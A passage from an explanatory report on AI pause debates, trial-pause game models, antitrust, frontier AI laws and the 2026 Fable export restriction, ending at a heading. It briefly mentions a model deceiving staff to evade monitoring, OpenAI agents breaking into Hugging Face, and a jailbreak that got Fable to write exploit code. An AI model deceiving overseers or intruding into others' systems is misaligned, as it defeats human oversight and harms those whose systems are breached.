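Although a joint slowdown looked unlikely, some people who feared a catastrophe urged the more careful companies to stop. The blogger Scott Alexander objected in "Against SURA" (SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness"). He defines SURA as three demands, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in a reply of 2 November. Companies that take the danger seriously must stop even if they expect the race to continue without them. Employees who take it seriously should quit, even if they work on safety and think their company better than its competitors. Countries that take it seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress whatever other countries do.

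Alexander favors a global pause. In an earlier dialogue, Astral Codex Ten's "Every Debate On Pausing AI", his supporter of a pause keeps proposing a deal with China, with agreed "red lines" to start the pause and "green lines" to end it, while the opponent keeps responding as if the proposal were for America to stop alone. In "Against SURA" he calls any strategy of working for a global pause Plan A, and everything else Plan C. He prefers Plan A but doubts that the pause will happen, so he expects a large share of the good outcomes to come from Plan C, in which the careful companies stay in the race, build up a lead, and use it to work on safety at the most dangerous point.

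He worries that some ways of promoting Plan A damage Plan C. If the careful companies stop, their safety staff resign, and the global pause never comes, less careful companies will build the most powerful models. He thinks SURA makes sense only to someone who accepts further claims, such as that Plan C is almost certain to fail, that racing is morally forbidden whatever the consequences, or that resignations bring a pause much closer.

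Whether a campaign for stopping alone does more good than harm depends heavily on the odds that Plan C would work. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the campaign would raise the chance of a global pause from 10 to 15 percent, and that things go well 95 percent of the time if the pause happens. If Plan C would otherwise work 75 percent of the time, the campaign does more good than harm only if it lowers that figure by less than about 1.2 percentage points. The limit rises to about 4.4 points if Plan C would otherwise work only 20 percent of the time.

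People in this argument do hold views that far apart. Alexander put the overall chance of doom at 25 percent and thought a really good version of Plan C would work more than 90 percent of the time. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found it "extremely wild" to expect anyone with a lead of six to 12 months to solve alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the aims its developers intend.

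Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander that Plan A may well fail, that the world as a whole should prepare for both outcomes, and that Plan C would suffer if every careful company and employee followed SURA completely. But nobody can make that choice for all of them. One engineer decides whether to resign, or one company decides whether to stop, and Mowshowitz expects reasonable steps of this kind to help on balance even if there is never a global pause. If he is right, the campaign in the example doesn't lower Plan C's chances, so there is no trade-off. He also argues on moral grounds that someone who helps to build a thing that might kill everyone needs a very good reason, and he does not accept "if I don't, someone else will" as one.

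He has also questioned how much a company gains by staying in the lead. Anthropic describes its strategy as a "race to the top", in which it sets an example that competitors feel pressure to copy. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that a company in second place can also use this strategy. If so, a company that lost its lead by pausing would lose less influence than Plan C assumes. A visible pause might attract recruits in the same way, though nobody has yet tried one for that purpose.

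### Buterin's objection and Alexander's answer

Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied on 28 November in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). In his description of Plan C, the careful companies race and widen their lead. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they agree among themselves to pause. They use the pause to make one AI as safe as they can, then release it at the last moment before the less careful companies catch up.

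Buterin thinks this is equivalent to the cruder nationalist argument for racing, that powerful AI is dangerous, "we" are the good side, and so we must build it first. He appeals to a principle he learned partly from Alexander's older essays, that people should act in ways that would improve the world if everyone did the same. He thinks Plan C fails this test because any company can believe that it is the careful one. He claims only medium confidence in these views.

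The objection is a good one when it comes to how rivals see Plan C. From outside, a company that speeds up in order to be responsible later looks just like one that speeds up to win, and its competitors will respond to the speed. Buterin's principle is less helpful to a company in a race that others will continue anyway.

*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes part of Alexander's answer. Alexander repeats that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most careful companies, though he accepts that this may fail. He rejects the idea that the better side should give up once bargaining has failed. He wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender on the grounds that war is evil, or ask a country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs. He also wouldn't ask good people to stop voting for the less bad party, or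 to leave Twitter to the worst people on it.

Ben Pace thinks these comparisons leave out that the careful company is also building the dangerous technology. He imagines drug cartels in Mexico arming to overthrow the government, while a group of citizens arms to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. A government that had stopped the cartels would hardly reward the citizens.

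Each set of analogies assumes an answer to the disputed question of whether a careful company's model protects people from a careless company's model or is another model that could kill them. A nuclear arsenal deters other arsenals even if nobody uses it, but a powerful model that its developer can't control deters nobody. Alexander's comparisons are therefore sound to the extent that careful companies would make safe models, and the argument again depends on the odds of Plan C.

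A company's pause in training is also easier to reverse than a country's decision to surrender or scrap its arsenal, because the company still has its models, staff and chips.

### Irving's trial pause

Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, builds on this possibility in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026). He complains that Alexander attacked only the weakest form of stopping alone, in which a company stops for good and its best people leave, and he describes a better form.

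A leading company that says it has paused capability research may have stopped only its frontier training runs, or also the small-scale experiments aimed at making models more capable. Outsiders can more easily check a pause on frontier runs alone, because those runs use a great deal of computing power. But the company could keep collecting ideas for the next run, so a long pause might be followed by a jump in capabilities. Pausing the experiments too would prevent more of this, but someone would have to decide which ones count as capability research.

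The company would define the pause itself, in terms of its existing teams and projects. Irving sees this as a big advantage over a negotiated pause, which would need a single definition that suited rivals with different structures. The company would also say that it wanted to work with other companies and countries to strengthen the definition and gradually make it more compatible with what they do. But as with the safety policies, a company that writes its own definition can choose one that requires it to give up little.

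During the pause, staff move to alignment research and products. This addresses Alexander's fear that a pause would scatter the people needed for Plan C. Product work also keeps revenue coming in, so the company can afford to wait longer. But it may also pay for a larger training run later, and making a model more useful to customers is sometimes hard to distinguish from making it more capable.

The company resumes training if its pause does not lead others to pause. Under this rule, it risks losing a few months but does not give its competitors a decisive lead.

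Irving disputes Alexander's suggestion that companies would always find it easier to agree to a pause that depends on others than to pause alone. A company willing to stop by itself would seem even more willing to stop alongside everyone else, but Irving's objection is based on what the company would have to do later. A company pausing alone tells its own teams to stop, whereas one that has promised to pause if others do must decide whether they have, using evidence that is ambiguous and that its rivals have reasons to distort.

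Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is hard to apply because it can't easily tell whether a rival has paused. A rival that releases no model for four months may have paused, but its last training run may have failed, or it may be using a better model internally without saying so. If it announces a pause, it may have defined the word so that its most important project can continue. Executives would have to make a very expensive decision by reasoning about what a competitor wants them to believe, and Irving doubts that companies often act on evidence like that.

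Irving seems right that such a promise is hard to carry out, but it is easy to make because it commits nobody to anything until everyone else has acted. In January 2026, for example, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every other company and country would pause too. He replied, "I think so," according to the exchange reproduced in Shapira's *Special Report*.

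Irving's plan only partly avoids the problem of ambiguous evidence, because the company still has to judge whether others have followed. But it makes that judgment after it has stopped, and a fixed end date would make the judgment easier. The company could resume on that date unless rivals had given it good evidence that they had stopped too, so rivals who wanted the pause to continue would have a reason to supply that evidence.

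### Three rules on the same facts

To compare the possible rules, suppose the payoffs in the earlier two-developer example apply each month for a year. Each developer gets 3 if both pause and 1 if both race. If only one pauses, it gets 0 and the other gets 4. Developer A can choose an unconditional pause, which continues whatever B does; a matching pause, which starts only once B has paused; or a trial pause, which starts immediately and ends after three months if B hasn't paused.

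| A's rule | If B never pauses | If B pauses one month after A does |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional pause | A gets 0, B gets 48 | A gets 33, B gets 37 |
| Matching pause | A gets 12, B gets 12 | A gets 12, B gets 12 |
| Three-month trial pause | A gets 9, B gets 21 | A gets 33, B gets 37 |

The matching pause is the safest for A, but it can fail even when both developers want to stop. If each waits for the other, both race all year and get 12, whereas pausing together from the start would have given them 36 each. Neither learns anything about the other, because sincere and insincere developers behave the same way. The people who signed the July statement are in a similar position. They established that many of them wanted a way to slow down together, but their companies kept racing.

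An unconditional pause is the clearest signal to rivals because the company that pauses gives up the most, but it is also the easiest for rivals to exploit. If B cares only about its own score, it will race, because it gets 48 by racing and 37 by joining the pause.

With a trial pause, B does better by following than by racing. It now gets only 21 by racing, because A goes back to work after three months, and 37 by following. Irving's exit clause therefore limits A's losses and also gives B its reason to stop, which is the threat that A will resume. A company that removed the clause to show it was serious would make its rivals less likely to follow.

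Compared with waiting, A loses 3 points by trying a pause if B never pauses, and gains 21 if B follows. The trial is therefore worthwhile if A thinks B is at least one in eight likely to follow. That threshold is probably too low for AI, because the example assumes that A can rejoin the race on equal terms. If a three-month delay put A out of contention permanently, so that it got nothing for the rest of the year, the chance would have to be at least 36 percent. The real situation may come closer to this the faster AI speeds up its own development, in which case a company would lose less by trying a pause earlier.

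The result also depends on B preferring a joint pause to a joint race. If B sees no danger and values a joint pause at only 1 a month, it gets 15 by following and 21 by racing, so it ignores the trial. Altman and Hassabis have at least said they would like the industry to go more slowly. Musk's remark that research was unlikely to slow is less encouraging.

B could also announce a pause and secretly keep training. Anthropic's Jack Clark and Marina Favaro had warned in June that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026). In the example, B gets 48 if it cheats all year without being caught and 21 if A finds out after three months and resumes. Cheating stops being worthwhile once A has at least a 41 percent chance of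 finding out by then. Evaluators inside each company could probably detect large training runs more reliably than that, though not small experiments. Amodei's first step therefore matters more to a trial pause than it appears to, because it lets a rival that has really stopped prove it.

When A has several rivals, it has to decide how many must follow before it extends the pause. If it requires all of them, including Chinese developers, a single refusal ends the trial. If it requires only the closest one or two, it is more likely to gain some time, though perhaps less.

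OpenAI paused in August and September but did not offer to stay paused if others joined, so its pauses did not test this idea. Competitors kept working during those weeks, but that is weak evidence of how they would respond to such an offer.

### Antitrust limits on slowing down together

Even willing rivals might not be legally allowed to make such a deal. Amodei acknowledged that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". The Tribune's *Is Amodei's call for an AI pause self-serving* asks whether US antitrust law might be an obstacle to major companies acting together to restrict production.

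Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge many agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But when competitors plainly agree to fix prices or limit output, courts condemn the agreement without that inquiry, because buyers almost always end up with less choice or higher prices. An agreement not to train or release better models for six months looks a lot like a limit on output. Customers would get fewer and worse products than under competition, and each company would avoid the cost of keeping up. Companies that break this law risk criminal prosecution, and private plaintiffs can sue for three times their losses.

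In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the kind of defence companies might offer for the agreement, that it protects the public from a dangerous race. The society had barred its members from competing on price, and argued that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that a defendant can't justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful, since only Congress can make that exception.

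The government has also objected to agreements to slow research. In 1969 it sued American carmakers for agreeing to delay developing pollution controls, and the companies settled. The carmakers' agreement held back a safety technology, while an AI pause would be meant to give safety work time to catch up. But the case shows that an agreement between competitors to innovate more slowly can be unlawful even if it doesn't involve prices.

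Agreements on safety standards are easier to defend. If companies shared the results of dangerous-capability tests, or agreed on how to run them, a court would probably apply the rule of reason. The antitrust risk grows as a standard gets closer to fixing how much each company may train, or when.

One advantage of going first is that a company is free to pause by itself, and others are free to copy it if each decides independently. But Irving's exit clause could raise antitrust problems. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts. Valassis had said on a public call with investors that it would stop fighting its main rival for customers, and would return to its old pricing if the rival didn't respond in kind. The commission treated this as an unlawful invitation to collude, although it did not allege that the rival had accepted.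 "We have paused, and will resume if you don't" has a similar form. Regulators might well treat a safety pause more leniently than a plan to raise prices, but a company would want legal advice before announcing the condition.

None of the existing protections fits a pause well. Companies can ask the Justice Department to state in a business review letter whether it currently intends to challenge a plan, but private plaintiffs and state governments can still sue. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees the rule of reason for joint research ventures, and limits damages for ventures that notify the government. But its definition of a joint venture largely excludes agreements that restrict the members' other research, as a pause is meant to do.

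The closest fit may be section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which gives companies a defence against antitrust claims for carrying out voluntary agreements that the government sponsors for national defence. The government used it in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment for the pandemic. Officials would have to find a threat to national defence, and the attorney general would have to find that no less anticompetitive arrangement could achieve the same purpose. Applying a law about securing supplies to an agreement to produce less would be new, and it would need the support of an administration whose president had just rejected a slowdown.

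Congress could instead pass a narrow antitrust safe harbour for AI. It might let companies agree, under a regulator's supervision, on when to stop training and how to check that others have stopped, while forbidding them to discuss prices or customers. The Tribune reports that Hassabis and colleagues are developing a standards body as a partnership between government and industry. Government participation would not by itself exempt the members from antitrust law, so a body that set limits on training would still need similar protection.

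A legal requirement to slow down would avoid most of the antitrust problem. Companies that separately obey the same law have not made an agreement with one another, and since the Supreme Court's 1961 *Noerr* decision they have generally been free to lobby together for such a law. The July statement asked the government to act, so it carried much less legal risk than a promise between the same companies would have.

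## Legal thresholds and government orders

The main AI laws in the European Union, California and New York require certain companies to assess their models, publish safety plans and report accidents, but do not make them slow down. A fixed trigger, usually the amount of computing power used to train a model, determines which companies must comply. The US government has also acted without a fixed trigger, restricting two Anthropic models by private letter in June 2026, three days after their release.

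### Laws triggered by computing power

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Systemic risk means, roughly, that the model is capable enough to do serious harm across the EU. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It may argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite reaching the threshold, but the Commission can reject that argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, for example because of its test results or its number of users.

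Developers of these models must evaluate them (including by trying to break their safeguards), reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out how to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. Under the Code, each signatory has to define risk tiers for at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do, and each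 danger must have at least one tier that the model has not reached. The company also describes in advance which safeguards each tier would need. This is close to Karnofsky's if-then commitment and includes a safety margin like the buffer he suggested.

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training run and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has additional duties. It must publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from its internal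 use of its models. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amendment brought the law much closer to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment defines large developers by revenue instead of computing power. Illinois has also enacted a law on safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

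### What happens when a model crosses the line

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue plans to train a model in 2027 with 400 billion parameters on 50 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, which gives

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

If the company spreads the work evenly over 100 days, it passes the European threshold on the ninth day and the American threshold on the 84th. Its duties begin sooner, because under all three laws they depend partly on what a developer plans to do. If the company adopts this training plan on 1 March, it has until 15 March to notify the Commission. California doesn't require a notice, but the company counts as a frontier developer as soon as training starts. The company can't develop the model in New York, even partly, until it has filed a disclosure statement, which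 mostly covers its ownership and contact details.

When the company releases the model, California and New York both require it to publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and how far outsiders took part in them. If the company discovers on 1 June that the model has deceived staff to get around monitoring, in a way that clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe, it must tell New York by 4 June and California by 16 June.

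| | European Union | California | New York (from 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Same as California |
| Due on crossing it | Notice to the Commission within two weeks | No notice; large developers publish a safety framework | Large developers file a disclosure statement and publish a safety framework |
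| Incident report | Without undue delay; under the Code, within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services | 72 hours, to an office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Imminent danger to life | No separate deadline | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority |
| Maximum penalty | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

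For this company, the European maximum fine is about $60 million, far more than the American fines. If a missing safeguard held back a product that earned a tenth of the company's revenue, each week of delay would cost $3.8 million. A company that cared only about money would therefore pay a $1 million fine and release the product. Fines for several violations could add up, though, and a lawsuit by the state's attorney general would also bring bad publicity. New York's original bill had higher penalties, of $10 million and $30 million.

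Smaller developers face even less pressure. In both states, frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue must report incidents, but the main penalty clauses apply only to large developers. A well-funded start-up could train one of the world's most capable models before it had much revenue, and neither state could use those clauses to fine it for hiding an accident.

California's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a company that doesn't look for incidents has no deadline to meet. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the reporting period starts once the company knows enough to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident has happened. This makes it harder to gain time by delaying a formal finding, but a company can still avoid the deadline by never investigating.

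A fixed definition can also miss the event people most want to know about. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or bodily injury, one from tampering with a model's weights and the other from loss of control. A third requires harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The fourth, as in the example, involves a model deceiving its own developer. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face hurt nobody. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the attack, and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thought this was a mistake.

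OpenAI later asked California to fill part of the gap. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. New York's law uses the same four definitions and would not have covered the attack either, but the state's new office can add reporting requirements by regulation, without new legislation.

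### Making a company's own trigger enforceable

SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe its capability thresholds and the safeguards it applies when a model reaches them. The company chooses both, but the attorney general can sue if it breaks the framework. A promise such as "we will not release a model above this level without these protections" becomes a legal duty as long as it stays in the framework. The RAISE Act works the same way.

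Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company has followed its framework. SB 53 therefore protects employees who work on these risks from retaliation if they report a violation to the attorney general. It also bars large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

Both states still let a company change its promise, as long as it publishes any material change, with reasons, within 30 days of making it. A company can also keep its more demanding promises out of the document that the law covers. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Two months later, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. SB 53 was in force by then but did not prevent this.

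Making promises enforceable also gives companies a reason to write vaguer ones. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's defence depended on an ambiguous passage in its framework. Company lawyers will probably conclude from such disputes that precise thresholds increase legal risk.

Neither California nor New York orders a pause when a capability appears. New York's ban on working without a disclosure statement applies regardless of how dangerous the model is. Earlier bills went further. One version of the RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, would have required developers to implement safeguards "to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm". California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required a means of shutting models down, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency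 Law for Frontier Models*.

The EU's Code comes closest, because its signatories agree to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be because the model is approaching the next risk tier, the company must act before continuing, for example by adding safeguards or withdrawing the model. This amounts to a conditional pause, though the company defines the tiers and decides whether its model has reached them. The Commission can check that judgment, and under the Act it can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

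### Whether lawmakers have adopted if-then rules

People who worry about AI risk disagree about whether any of this counts as adopting if-then commitments. Sceptics say nobody has worked out how to connect a test of a model's abilities to a law. In their view, the proposals that gained support were more direct, such as liability for harm or a moratorium on building data centres. They point out that the EU's duties apply to every large model from the start, even if it has shown no dangerous capability. They also remember that advocates presented if-then rules as an alternative to computing thresholds, which the advocates thought too restrictive to win support.

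Defenders of conditional commitments reply that SB 53 and the EU's Code both contain substantial parts of the idea, while laws explicitly meant to slow AI down have made no progress. They also say that the broader practice of testing for danger and then adding safeguards made later legislation possible.

Much of this disagreement is about definitions. In 2024 the newsletter Transformer distinguished three ways of enforcing if-then commitments: companies could make them voluntarily, governments could force companies to write and keep their own, or governments could write them. It preferred the second, arguing that nobody yet knew enough about dangerous capabilities to put particular ones into law. California and New York have roughly taken this approach. Their statutes use computing power as the trigger, while the capability triggers are in documents that the companies control. The sceptics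 are right that neither state has enacted a rule of the form "if a model can do X, its developer must stop". But they understate the change since 2023, when a company that ignored its own threshold risked only its reputation.

### The June 2026 restriction on Claude Fable

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable was open to the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected security partners. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department restricting both.

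The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting the models or giving any foreign national access to them, inside or outside the United States. This applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to the Reuters report *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Miami Herald, 2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company would disable both models for everyone. The company later explained that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

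Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the Commerce Department's letter. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. Officials often use these "is-informed" letters to stop sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered foreign nationals everywhere.

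The department's authority to issue the order was doubtful. Customers use these models over the internet and never receive a copy. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had advised that remote access to software is not an export unless the underlying technology is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought the department did not yet have that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order struck down.

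Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get the models. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details. It understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces this concern to a report by Amazon researchers. The researchers had prompted Fable to find several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result. But more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restriction, and the government published no analysis to the contrary.

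The restriction ended in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a group of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the group at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June, 18 days after the controls began, Lutnick withdrew them completely, citing an evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Anthropic restored public access to Fable on 1 July.

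Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocked more harmless coding requests. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models and quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and offered staff and computing power for joint research. Nobody outside the negotiations can tell which of these steps persuaded Lutnick, because the department had not published any conditions for lifting the order. Four members of Congress from both parties had asked for those conditions on 18 June in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They also asked whether the department had tested other companies' models against the same standard.

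In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. Lawmakers asked him about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House before the letter went out. Kessler said the government had assessed the risks itself and had not acted on "a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026).

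Some people who want AI development to stop were pleased anyway. Shapira, in *Why I'm Happy the US Government BANNED Claude Fable*, called the government's handling a "clown show" but welcomed the precedent, because nobody could now claim that governments can't pause AI. That overstates the order, which cut off access to two finished models but did not stop Anthropic from training the next one. The order does show that officials can take a leading model off the market within hours.

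### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* describes the four layers of oversight that it asks of each company:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and prevent them from hacking into other systems.
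2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the safeguards.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the process and receives the auditors' reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The Accord sets no capability threshold or deadline, and no auditor's finding would oblige a company to stop anything. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign.

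The text allows for Congress or regulators to turn these steps into law later. State law may already give some of them force. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they build "industry-consensus best practices" into their frameworks. The state's attorney general could sue a signatory that skips the Accord's outside audit, but only if the company had already written the audit into its SB 53 framework.

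### Predictability and discretion

Computing power is the kind of observable trigger that Schelling recommended. A developer knows before training begins whether it will exceed the threshold, and the duties apply without proof that the model is dangerous.

Training compute is also only a rough guide to danger, and it becomes less reliable over time. Anthropic's policy gives an example in which algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer could match a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations in two years and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three, which is below the European threshold. Developers can also deliberately stay under a threshold, for instance by training a small model on a larger one's answers or by letting a model reason for longer when people use it. The Commission can update its threshold without a new act of parliament,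 and can designate models below it. In California, a state department will recommend updated definitions every year from 2027, but they will take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

An official with discretion can respond quickly to evidence that no legislator foresaw. The Commerce Department acted three days after Fable's release, while California allows 15 days just to report an incident. But companies cannot tell what will prompt the official to act. Anthropic argued that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible for any developer, so recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases. If so, every company's models already met the supposed trigger, which means it could not deter anyone and the department was choosing whom to punish on some other basis.

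Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. This made it easy to suspect that the order was retaliation, though there is no public proof that it was. On the livestream where Shapira spoke, the host Prakash Narayanan worried that unstructured regulation of this kind looked selective and almost vengeful. A published standard would have made the accusation easier to answer.

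Discretion can also discourage cooperation. Anthropic had tested Fable's safeguards with the government before launch, and a person close to the company told Reuters that officials had approved the release. If that is true, cooperating did not protect the company. A presidential order of 2 June had set up a voluntary process for developers to show the government a model up to 30 days before release. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not use that process. This threat works only if companies that comply can expect the government to leave them alone. They also need to know what compliance involves, but in August the White House would not say whether it would publish the finished framework, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*.

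A company that has seen a jailbreak report lead to a recall may keep the next one quiet or describe it as minor. The visible evidence so far suggests more openness instead. Anthropic promised to share more and invited outside researchers to submit jailbreaks. Another developer previewed its next models to the government and, at the government's request, released them first to a small group of partners. But companies took these steps in public and under pressure, and successful concealment would not be visible yet. Fixed rules can also discourage disclosure when the duty to report depends on discovering something.

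Fixed thresholds and government discretion can also work together. The EU uses a fixed threshold to decide which developers must open their models to scrutiny, then gives the Commission discretion over individual models. The Act defines the Commission's powers, and courts can review them. Amodei's proposed waiting period, which an agency could extend, has a similar structure. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it follows a transparent process set out in law.

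After the Fable episode, Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for rating how severe jailbreaks are. The scale would measure how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how hard it is to find. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would have scored low on the first measure, since weaker models could do the same things. If officials had used such a scale in June, they would have had to explain why they acted despite that score, or produce evidence that it was wrong.

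## Experiments and game models of AI races

These laws mostly let developers choose their own pace, so a lot depends on what people do when a rival may overtake them. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Fernández Domingos and Han tested this with paid volunteers.

Each volunteer ran an imaginary company in a race against one other volunteer. In every round, both chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved a company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. Each earned 1 point for the round if both chose Safe, and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6. After each round, both saw the other's choice and progress.

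The race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth and every later round, it ended with probability 0.2, which gives an average of nine rounds. The company in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize. But winners, and only winners, could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned. The chance of a setback was a maximum risk (10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner that had played Unsafe in six of nine rounds faced a 40 percent risk.

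Two players who always play Safe can each expect 59 points. Two who always play Unsafe can each expect about 61 points when the maximum risk is 10 percent, 27 at 60 percent and 7 at 90 percent. Racing therefore leaves both players slightly better off at the lowest risk and much worse off at the other two.

Mutual safety is fragile even when the risk is high. Suppose the maximum setback risk is 90 percent, the race lasts nine rounds and the rival always plays Safe. A player who plays Unsafe once wins by half a step and faces a setback risk of only 10 percent, which raises the expected score from 59 points to 99. Schelling's point about rivals who advance in small steps applies here, because a trigger that responds only to repeated violations would miss a single violation, which is the most profitable kind.

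### What the volunteers did

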